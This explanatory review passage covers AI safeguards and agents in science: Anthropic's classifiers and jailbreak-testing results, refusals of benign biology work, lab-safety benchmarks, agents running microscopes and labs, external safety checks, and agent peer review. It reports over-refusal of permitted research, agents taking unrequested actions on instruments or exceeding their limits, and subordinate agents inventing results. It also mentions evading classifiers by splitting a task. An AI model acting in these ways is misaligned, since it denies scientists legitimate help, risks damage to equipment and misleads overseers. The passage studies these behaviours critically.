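Model developers can also add safeguards that do not depend on the model itself refusing. One is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the main model's input or output and estimates whether it is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and used it to generate training examples. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model produced it. When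 the rules changed, Anthropic could generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a successor that screens each answer together with the request, because an answer can look innocent on its own. This took about 50% more compute, so they split the screening into two stages. A check that uses little compute covers all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead only to a second check.

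In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed:

P(harmful) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of the model's internal values at one point in the text, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ again turns the result into a probability. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens so that the probe would not mark a whole answer as harmful because of one odd word. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model computes x anyway.

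This system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the version that used one large classifier for everything. Anthropic's first classifiers had added 23% to computing costs. If that figure still applies, the new system adds about 0.23 × 1.5 / 40, or just under 1%. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first system.

Protection also seems to have improved, though the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to a system of the first type, and two in 226,000 queries to the version that reads requests and answers together. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four, so finding two could be luck. The evidence for the final system is stronger, because testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and none found a single jailbreak that drew out answers to all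 eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the testing programme did find such jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The testers were trying to get answers to dangerous questions, not to steer an agent through a research project. Classifiers should have one advantage in agents, because if the developer runs them alongside the model, they check every call a scaffold makes, whatever instructions the scaffold adds. But one call may contain only a harmless-looking part of a divided task, and a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the classifiers out.

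### Blocked researchers and vetted access

A classifier that flags only 0.05% of traffic can still interrupt some users often, because the flags do not fall evenly on all users. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and all the flags fell on it, the classifier would interrupt 5% of biology exchanges, and virologists might encounter it every day.

Developers can also choose to block much more. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the overall rate at under 5% of sessions. According to Constantin, they initially caught almost all biology queries. Anthropic's tests had found that the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that they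 could not get elsewhere.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Its examples are mostly everyday tasks, such as interpreting laboratory results or learning biology. Constantin reports that dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained restricted, so specialists in those fields may have gained less. The 85% figure does not measure how many harmful requests the new rules let through.

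Some scientists were still frustrated in September. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research how a published laboratory method removes human material from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert on the method, scored the best answers from two of the open-weight models at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. The test used only one question and one grader, but it shows how easily a blocked researcher can switch to another model. It does not show that the open-weight models would have answered a dangerous question.

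*BioFirewall* (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale by asking two Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence. Sonnet 5 refused toxins about twice as often as benign sequences, so its refusals are some evidence of a hazard. But if one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 376 harmless ones. Its refusals also hindered a safety task, because it can't screen sequences it won't examine.

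A high rate of false refusals can still be a rational choice. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, c the cost of blocking an honest user and C the cost of helping a malicious one. Blocking is the better choice when

pC > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(c + C)

A developer who considers helping an attacker 999 times as bad as blocking a scientist should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious. That includes a request with a 0.2% chance, even though 499 of every 500 people who send it are innocent. Scientists who weigh the two harms differently may agree with the developer about how rarely such requests are malicious and still disagree about whether to block them.

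Vetted access can help by lowering p, the chance that a user is malicious. If checking a user's identity and institution lowers that chance from 0.2% to 0.02%, the same request falls below the threshold and the model should answer it. OpenAI has taken this approach with GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. In May 2026, it extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In October, it offered sponsored access to eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a newer version, alongside controls on the model and the system.

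But credentials can't settle every case. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report (McPhillips, 2026), describes accounts that Anthropic had blocked by September. The company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. It described the people in its case studies as working scientists. They had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but the company could not be certain whether they intended harm. Vetting might have kept such users out, but a qualified scientist who passes the checks could still intend harm. Small or poorly connected laboratories may also find it hard to qualify.

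### Testing complete agents

Lee and colleagues have shown that a model's refusals do not reliably carry over to an agent. It is still unclear which parts of a scaffold weaken them and whether developers' classifiers compensate. A stronger test would run current models from several companies, alone and in the scaffolds that laboratories use, with the classifiers on and off. It would add the scaffold's parts one at a time, starting with its standing instructions. It would give each adaptive attack the same budget against every system and repeat it often enough to measure chance variation.

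The test would also need legitimate requests from working scientists that closely resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, as SafeScientist nearly did. Under secure conditions, specialists would judge whether a harmful answer was correct and gave real help. They would examine the tool calls as well as the final text.

If the scaffold's instructions turned out to weaken refusals, its developers could rewrite them and test again. If refusals faded as the history grew, model developers would have to include long agent runs in safety training. If classifiers stopped most attacks on complete agents while letting legitimate work through, weakened refusals would matter much less.

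## What happens when the agent controls instruments

A model that refuses every malicious request can still damage a microscope by mistake. Tang and colleagues and *Safe-SDL* differ on how much scientific knowledge protects against such mistakes. Researchers have tested models on written safety questions, on photographs of laboratory benches and on working instruments. Doing well on one kind of test only weakly predicts doing well on the others.

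### Safety questions on paper

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The latest version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. In each open-ended task, the model either predicts what will happen after a specific unsafe action or lists the dangers in a laboratory from a written description.

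| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 86.6% | GPT-4o |
| Multiple choice with a picture | 85.0% | GPT-4o |
| Predicting the result of an unsafe action | 85.9% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Listing the dangers in a scenario | 67.9% | GPT-4o-mini |

The best score for predicting consequences was about the same as the best score on multiple-choice questions, so the open-ended format can't be the main difficulty. Models did worse when nobody had pointed out the danger, which is the usual situation for an agent in a laboratory.

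In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. When asked which risks remain if everyone works correctly, GPT-4o repeatedly named fire but left out burns from the hot containers and the harm from breathing too much vapour. Across all models, the average score was 70% for naming the most common hazards but only 53% for spotting improper operation.

The model rankings on this task should be read with some caution, because a longer list has more chances to match the experts' answers. GPT-4o-mini ranked first partly because it wrote more, and GPT-4o overtook it when both had to list the same number of hazards. The models are also old now. Adding tools helped little at the time. ChemCrow gave no consistent improvement over the same models without it, and ordinary retrieval often lowered scores, as it did in the medical study of retrieved documents.

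Zhou and colleagues worry most about overtrust, warning that fluent advice can give researchers an "illusion of understanding" and lead them to act on suggestions without checking them. In their survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5. Since 3 is the midpoint of the scale, this doesn't show blind trust. But an incomplete list of hazards is easy to trust because everything on it may be true. A student who reads three correct warnings about fire, for example, has little reason to suspect that the list omits burns.

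### Hazards in photographs

An agent that runs a robot has to spot hazards in what its cameras show. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 164 tasks built from photographs of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The tasks range from harmless to ones the robot should refuse outright. More than 30 models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes and did open-ended tasks in which they had to list what was unsafe, explain the hazard and write a safe plan.

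One measure compares the model's list of unsafe factors, A, with the experts' list, B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If the experts name four factors and the model names five, three of which match, then J is 3/6, or 50%. J falls both when the model misses a danger and when it raises a false alarm.

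| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Overlap with experts' list | Serious risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 36.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9% | 48.6% | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 24.3% | 28.6% |

The open-ended score averages ten measures, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. But trained people scored less than five points lower on the open-ended tasks than on multiple choice, while the models in the table scored 23 to 32 points lower, so the models had trouble with the open-ended tasks that the people did not. Multiple-choice scores also didn't predict open-ended scores. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both got 73.2% on multiple choice, but Claude scored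 51.2% on the open-ended tasks, almost ten points more than GPT-4o.

Part of the problem is visual perception. Attention maps showed that the models focused mainly on opaque, high-contrast objects and little on transparent glassware. Sharper images helped, and close views from the wrist cameras were especially useful for judging small hazards. Current models may see glass better.

Sun and colleagues also found that a language model was a lenient judge of safety plans. It gave GPT-5.2's plans 86.6%, but only half of them matched what the experts would do. It gave the human plans 88.4%, and 85.4% of those matched. A plan can differ from the experts' plan and still be safe, so GPT-5.2's true score is probably between the two figures. No robot carried out any of the plans.

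### A hundred tasks on a real microscope

An atomic force microscope moves a sharp tip, mounted on a tiny flexible beam called a cantilever, across a surface. A detector measures how the beam bends, and software turns the readings into a map of the surface's height or friction.

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected language models to an atomic force microscope in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. In their system, AILA, a planner passes each request to one of two agents. One looks up the microscope's documentation and writes Python code to operate it, and the other processes the images. If the code fails, the agent receives the error message and can try again up to 20 times.

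The researchers wrote 100 tasks and ran each three times per model on the physical instrument. They classed 56 as basic, such as changing a setting, and 44 as advanced, such as taking an image and calculating how rough the surface is. They checked the logs and the microscope's software by hand.

| Model | Trials that failed | Main causes, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | Faulty code, 21.7% |
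| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Wrong agent chosen, 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.6% | Faulty code, 32.0%; wrong agent chosen, 27.3% |

GPT-4o departed from its instructions in another 5.7% of its trials and chose the wrong agent or tool in the remaining 1.6%. Its overall success rate was 65%. The article defines success in two ways, as a task on which all three trials succeeded and as an average score with half marks for partly correct work. The published rates are probably average scores, because a share of 100 tasks would be a whole number and GPT-3.5's rate is 32.8%. If so, the 65% doesn't mean that GPT-4o succeeded at 65 of the tasks in all three trials.

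GPT-4o scored 88.3% on tasks that needed only the documentation and 33.3% on those that needed only image analysis. It did better with detailed instructions. Given a prompt that supplied the plan, it measured friction on graphite at six settings of the force on the tip, took an image at each one and plotted the results. This doesn't show that it could design such an experiment itself.

Claude models had led earlier tests on materials science questions, yet here Claude failed far more often than GPT-4o. Mandal and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a field does not translate into experimental ability. Their breakdown of errors supports a narrower conclusion, because more than half of Claude's failures came from handing the task to the wrong agent, a mistake about AILA's software that has little to do with microscopes or materials. Connecting Claude to the tools differently gave similar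 results. Removing the division into agents made GPT-4o worse and made little difference to the other models, but that comparison covered only ten tasks.

### Actions that nobody asked for

In one trial, GPT-4o was told to change the cantilever but also moved the tip, which can damage it. In another, it was told to take an image and calculate the friction, and it performed extra actions. Other models did similar things. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the model may be acting from memory instead of following the request. They count it as a departure from instructions, a category that made up about 17 of 300 trials for GPT-4o.

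An agent can complete its task correctly and still take a harmful action that a test misses. For example, an agent might select the right cantilever and then, unasked, lower the tip until it touches the sample. The run would pass a test that checks only the cantilever setting. But the contact may have blunted the tip, in which case the next person to use the microscope would get poorer images with no obvious cause. Evaluators would catch the error only by reading the command log or watching the instrument.

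Mandal and colleagues restricted what the agent could do. They divided the microscope's functions into general operations, such as moving the tip and choosing the area to scan, and critical ones, such as aligning the laser or changing the factory calibration, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. The agent received no documentation for the critical operations, and its standing instructions were to use only the documentation it had. It was also instructed not to install software, and it did not do so when a user asked. The researchers considered having a person approve risky actions but left this out because waiting for approval would slow the laboratory down.

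These measures would not have prevented the unrequested tip movement, because moving the tip is a general operation whose safety depends on when the agent does it. Leaving a command out of the manual is also weaker than disabling it, since the command may be in the model's training data.

### Newer agents on instruments

Agents newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both date from 2024, operate equipment much better. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 37 physics experiments as virtual instruments that replay real data. Across 1,850 runs, ten combinations of model and software met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the marks they lost.

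The researchers then gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46%, and GPT-5.3-Codex met 81%, up from 44%. The agents evidently could do much of the analysis they had got wrong after running the experiment themselves. Having to plan measurements and work with a long history may have interfered, or the data they collected may have been worse. The test can't separate these causes, because the clean data removed both. It also can't show how the agents would treat fragile equipment, because virtual instruments don't break. The virtual instruments also didn't reproduce the slow drift of real hardware.

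A long history was a problem for the agent in *Openhagen Worlds* (2026). In one type of campaign, the agent calibrates an optical instrument, then uses the result in a chemical titration and a study of reaction rates. GPT-6.1 Sol solved four of eight such campaigns, while a reference solver solved all eight. In the failed runs that the researchers read, either numbers had dropped out of the model's input before the agent wrote them down, or its notes left them out.

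Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) returned to a physical instrument, the scanning tunnelling microscope, in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*. The microscope holds a metal tip so close to a surface that a small current flows between them, and it can show single atoms if the tip ends in one good point. Operators reshape a bad tip with voltage pulses or gentle contact, without knowing whether an attempt will help. In one run, a 5-volt pulse lasting one millisecond left the tip with several points, and an identical second pulse sharpened it.

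After an expert taught the agent the procedure, the researchers deliberately damaged a tip and left the agent to repair it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 71 minutes without help. When a scan showed a bump rising towards the tip, the agent withdrew the tip, and it used a gentler setting than the one it had learned. Claude Opus 5 repaired a different tip, and an expert checked both results. This is good evidence that a recent model can act carefully on what it knows, though two successes don't establish how often it will.

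The agents did worse with faults they had not been told about. When the motor that moves the tip over longer distances jammed, an agent noticed that the scans looked odd. It guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the surrounding glue, and it ordered longer movements. This is risky because a jammed motor may suddenly come free and carry the tip much further than intended. Later, after the operator had disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage, commands for 6,000 steps moved the tip by about 6.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The agent did eventually realise that it could not work out the tip's position from the number of steps it had ordered.

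When told about the jam, Opus 5 switched to short moves and checked each one. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini received the same instructions but kept ordering moves of up to 3,000 steps and failed.

In another run, the researchers fitted a tip they had secretly bent. The agent first reported that it could see the atomic pattern, but the operator rejected that report. The agent then went through all its procedures and stopped without working out that the tip was bent. The operator then tried and couldn't get a full image either. Cheng and colleagues accept that the available readings may not have been enough to identify the fault. The agent had no way to take the tip out and look at it, as a person can.

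Good results on familiar tasks may also not show which agent a laboratory should choose for new ones. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested 105 versions of an agent for X-ray microscopes made by their employer, ZEISS. They used 53 tests and 1,949 runs, on a simulator and on physical microscopes. They then trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. The model ranked a passing run above a failing one 78% of the time for new versions of the agent on known tests, but 55% of the time for tests it had not seen, where chance is 50%.

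The best version could still set up the microscope, centre a sample and start a scan. Its least reliable step was counting defects with code that it wrote during the run. Agents also exceeded their limits, as in the atomic force study. Versions that split the work between two agents exceeded the limits on time, model calls or tool calls more often, and Johnson and Abshire link this to agents that keep acting after finishing the job.

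### What goes wrong in automated laboratories

A project that mostly worked provides some of the best evidence of practical problems. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. A robot mixed the liquids and photographed the droplets, and an optimisation program used the results to choose the next mixture.

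The agent had written a program that recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, the worst possible value. When the program suggested a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make, it recorded 180 degrees for that mixture too, and its next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Then the lamp behind the droplets shifted slightly, and the image software could no longer find their outline. Two measurements failed, both on mixtures close to the best ones so far, and the false values steered the search away from those mixtures. For example, two nearby readings of 72 degrees and one false reading of 180 average 108.

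A person found the shifted lamp. Nobody had told the agent about it, but the agent worked out from the results that it should have treated failed measurements as missing data. It proposed a new search that would keep the 18 valid results and repeat failed measurements. The final mixture gave 67.8 degrees, still outside the target, and the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach it.

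Other documented faults also damaged results, not people:

- Möller and colleagues cite a search for catalysts in which a language model made reasoning errors without any outward sign, and only human inspection caught them.
- At a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, *APEXA* (2026) describes a text-only connection that could drop an agent's tool call without notice. The agent could then report a result from a step that had never run.
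- *Safe-SDL* recounts a case from other publications in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the target. The instrument could not tell them apart, so the system continued and ended up with a mixture.
- *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) names broken constraints and poor judgement of what is feasible as the most frequent failures in such laboratories. Agents waste trials on mixtures that separate, set too early or clog the dispenser.

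Many faults have nothing to do with a language model. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials. Work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. These stoppages are inconvenient, but safer than continuing with a wrong reading. The A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature*, which reported dozens of new materials, later needed a correction after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

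More alarming stories describe credible dangers but are mostly hypothetical, and none of the examples below is a record of an accident. In *Safe-SDL*, an AI planner orders a robot to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts that the mixture will reach 300°C, safety software rejects the command, and the planner adds the catalyst over 30 minutes instead. The paper presents this as a case study, but it reads like an illustration. *PREVENT* (2025) warns that a mobile robot may not notice a dropped vial or a spill. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) warns that scientists who work through remote software can't perceive a leak as someone in the room would. *LabRobFail* (2026) sorts robot failures into 11 types, including one in which a glass rod enters a beaker at the wrong angle and stirs the contents badly.

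None of these works reports an injury caused by a language-model agent controlling laboratory equipment. Zhou and colleagues cite 227 serious injuries and 57 deaths from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024, but those figures cover accidents in general and aren't evidence of harm from AI. The lack of reported injuries is only mildly reassuring because few agents control dangerous equipment without a person nearby. *Safe-SDL* also still calls for an international incident-reporting system like the one in aviation. Without such a system, a minor injury or a near miss might never become public.

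### Following one hazard from the page to the bench

The written tests and the instrument studies used different models and tasks, so nobody can yet calculate how well results on the written tests predict results with instruments. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews kinds of evaluation ranging from knowledge questions and tests of tool use to full experiments on real or realistic virtual equipment. A study could measure this directly by testing the same models on the same hazards in each kind of evaluation.

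To test how a model handles a jammed motor, researchers would first ask it a written question about why longer commands are dangerous when a motor stops responding. The model would then have to recognise the jam in a set of images, deal with one on a virtual microscope, and finally deal with one on a real microscope with a cheap tip and a worthless sample. Nobody would tell the model about the fault in the last two stages. The researchers would score every command as well as the final image, so they would also catch sleepwalking. Trained operators would face the same faults with the same readings, because people can't handle some faults either, as the bent tip showed.

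Such a study would need many models and many hazards, because with only a few of each, test scores and unsafe commands could correlate by chance. If the models that scored highest on written tests also sent the fewest unsafe commands, a laboratory could use those tests to screen out the worst candidates with little effort. If there were no such correlation, the laboratory would have to qualify each agent on its own instrument, and again after any change to the model or the task.

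Rare accidents would remain hard to measure. If n independent runs pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred accident-free runs, equal to the number of runs each model made in the atomic force study, would still be consistent with an accident rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 accident-free runs. Most of those would have to be on virtual instruments, which would first need to reproduce jams, drift and shifted lamps as they occur on real instruments.

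## Can checks outside the model contain its failures?

*Safe-SDL* points out that ordinary laboratory safety rules assume someone is present to judge a situation and step in. An agent may work overnight with nobody there, so laboratories put software and hardware checks between the model and the equipment, and have people or other agents review the results. These checks are good at stopping forbidden actions and finding numbers that don't match the data, but much worse at catching a permitted experiment based on a false belief.

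### Between the model and the equipment

A list of permitted actions is the simplest safeguard. With *PUDA* (2026), control software for self-driving laboratories, an agent can choose a named command and fill in its settings but can't rewrite the code that moves the hardware. The laboratory can also require a person's approval for riskier commands, such as heating a reactor or using up a sample.

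The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) simulates each protocol before a run and uses a compatibility table to reject combinations of reagents that could react dangerously. It also enforces limits on container volumes and mixing speeds. Such a table can only catch combinations it covers, which is a serious limitation in research on new compounds.

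Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, built hardware limits into experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms that electric fields hold in place. Their agent writes its own control programs, so a short list of commands would be too restrictive. A separate program, the safety filter, checks each script in four steps:

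1. It scans the code for forbidden operations.
2. It runs the code on simulated devices and records every voltage, frequency and pulse that the code would produce.
3. It compares each of these with the limits that operators have set for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues an authorisation that works once, for that exact request. It blocks a script that exceeds a limit, and refers a script to a person if it uses a device with no limits on file.

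The filter logs every decision, and past entries cannot be changed. The agent has no access to some equipment, including the oven that supplies the atoms.

The simulation cannot cover every possible run. It sets the photon count to zero for every reading, so it follows only one path through a program whose next step depends on what the instrument detects. A program with 20 readings, each leading to one of two steps, has 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million. The filter's approval is therefore reliable only for programs whose hardware operations do not depend on the readings.

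In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried staged approval in a chemistry laboratory. People prepared 28 small reactions to find out which oxidant produced the most of a certain dye. A researcher approved the agent's method, its budget of injections into the measuring instrument and the samples it could use, then separately gave it permission to act. The agent then chose the order of the measurements and interpreted the results. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

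The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had given permission. The other 11 were duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument, and none involved a chemical hazard. Nobody used the emergency stop, so the campaign didn't test it. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record, outside the approval step. The change did no harm, but approval offers little protection if people can change the limits without going through it.

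The table matches the six safeguards to the three kinds of failure.

| Safeguard | Factual error | Weak reasoning | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | Stops an invented command | Stops a plan that needs a forbidden step | Stops forbidden steps, but not misuse of permitted ones |
| Chemical screening | Stops a listed hazard that the model treats as safe | Stops a listed hazard that the plan overlooked | Stops listed hazards whatever the user wants |
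| Hardware limits | Stop a dangerous setting, but not a wrong one within the limits | Stop a bad plan only if it exceeds a limit | Stop a request to exceed a limit |
| Staged approval | Helps if the person knows the correct fact | Helps if the person sees the flaw in the plan | Helps if the approver is not the malicious user |
| Audit log | Lets people trace the error afterwards | Lets people find results that the agent ignored | Lets people connect requests that look harmless separately |
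| Independent emergency stop | Limits physical damage once a person or sensor detects trouble | The same | The same |

### Permitted experiments, wrong conclusions

Suppose the agent that measures friction uses a conversion factor that is twice the correct value. All its commands are on the permitted list, its loads are within the limits, and the log is complete. The laboratory still gets a coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.30, because none of these safeguards tests the conversion factor.

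The designers of both laboratory systems acknowledge this gap. Wang and colleagues' filter isn't meant to judge whether an experiment is sensible, and they expect mistakes about the physics to show up when the agent examines its results. The friction example shows why such mistakes might go unnoticed, since the wrong readings still lie on a straight line. In the trapped-ion experiments, limits on voltage can't help with the agent's main weakness, which was in recognising when it needed to look at a problem differently rather than in its knowledge of physics.

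Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". In their experiment, some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but produced little dye. An agent that ranked the oxidants by how much material they consumed would have chosen badly without breaking any rule. Their agent measured the dye itself, and its ranking matched a separate analysis of the same data. Three chemists reviewed its identification of the dye, and the team made a pure sample for comparison. These steps tested the conclusion, which the permission system did not do because it controlled only how the agent obtained the data.

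### A crystallography workflow that halts on errors

Some scientific fields have checks that software can apply to the result as well as the action. *NeuDiff Agent* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for crystallography at the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee. The TOPAZ instrument there fires neutrons at a crystal, and scientists work out the positions of the atoms from how the neutrons scatter. The agent helps a user turn the measured data into a structure ready for publication, but does not operate TOPAZ itself.

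The agent can use only approved functions, which run standard crystallography programs, and the user authorises each one. Fixed checks, called gates, separate the stages of the work:

- Before processing the data, the software checks that the settings are physically possible and consistent with one another, for instance that the crystal's symmetry fits its dimensions.
- After each calculation, it searches the program's log for signs of failure, such as a fit that did not converge or atoms that appear to vibrate implausibly far.
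- Before publication, it runs checkCIF, the standard validation program in crystallography, and requires a report with no alerts at the two most serious levels.

If a check fails, the workflow stops until the user approves a correction. The system records each tool call, its result and any correction, so that others can replay the analysis.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on one dataset, from the mineral scolecite. They ran the whole workflow five times with Gemini 3.0 Pro and five times with GPT-OSS-120B, and compared these runs with a single manual run by an experienced user.

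| Method | Runs | Time from first step to final file |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced user | 1 | 435 minutes |
| NeuDiff Agent with Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 86.5 minutes on average |
| NeuDiff Agent with GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 94.4 minutes on average |

The starting model of the crystal lacked reliable positions for its hydrogen atoms. After the agent helped to place them, the standard measure of disagreement between model and data fell from 0.185 to 0.055. That measure is

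R₁ = Σ |F_obs − F_calc| / Σ F_obs

where F_obs is the measured strength of each scattered beam and F_calc is the strength that the model predicts. A low value is good evidence for a structure, because the model has to match many beams at once.

The gates themselves had an easier test. checkCIF initially raised six alerts at the most serious level, and clearing the report took seven corrections. Six filled in missing information about the experiment, and the seventh put the elements of the chemical formula in the conventional order. The gates therefore caught an incomplete file, but nobody tested them with a deliberately wrong structure.

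The speed-up should also be read with some caution. Xiao and colleagues wrote the agent's fixed list of prompts from a recording of the unaided workflow, so someone had already worked out the order of the steps. They did not test a version of the agent without gates, so the comparison cannot show how much time the gates saved or added. The study does show that a halting workflow can be practical and that two quite different models can complete it.

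### Agents that check other agents

Few fields have a validation program as thorough as checkCIF, so developers often use another agent as the reviewer. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents can reject one another's work, and a safety agent must approve an experiment before it starts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check the others, caught all five before the final draft.

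*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026, reports the largest test so far. Maier (2026) describes the study and its results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments involved training or examining fairly small language models, so an agent could check a result by running code.

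Reviewers that ran code did well. Agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved output files reproduced every claim they tested. In another exercise, an agent turned 276 criticisms from referees into programs and ran them on the original data. The headline conclusion failed the test for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. About half of the major criticisms left the conclusion standing, so the tests were needed to tell which ones mattered.

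Reviewers that read only the text could barely tell faulty drafts from corrected ones. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were faulty, an objection from such a reviewer would raise the chance that a draft was faulty only from 50% to 11/(11 + 10), or 52%. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) had already warned that a reviewer without the code and data can't tell whether a paper's experiments took place.

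Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, found a similar difference in a more controlled test. They took 50 claims from an agent's research on variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditing agent identified the altered claims with an F₁ score of 0.965 out of 1 when it had the full research record, but 0.268 when it had only the report. The researchers were testing their own system, but they used the same auditor in both conditions.

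Checking a result with code does not show whether it was interpreted correctly. According to Maier, 552 of the agents' abstracts reported null results, and 68% of these treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance. Recomputing that graph from the saved files would have reproduced it exactly.

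Agents that share a model can share its mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%, but if half of the errors each one misses are in a shared blind spot, both miss about 5.3%. About two-thirds of the 936 agents used Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises a similar experience from a protein design competition, where one team's reviewer agent helped but shared assumptions with the agents it was checking.

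Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the study's agents produced more rigorous research than humans. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the papers from their text alone, a kind of review that worked poorly elsewhere in the study.

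### When nobody can rerun the experiment

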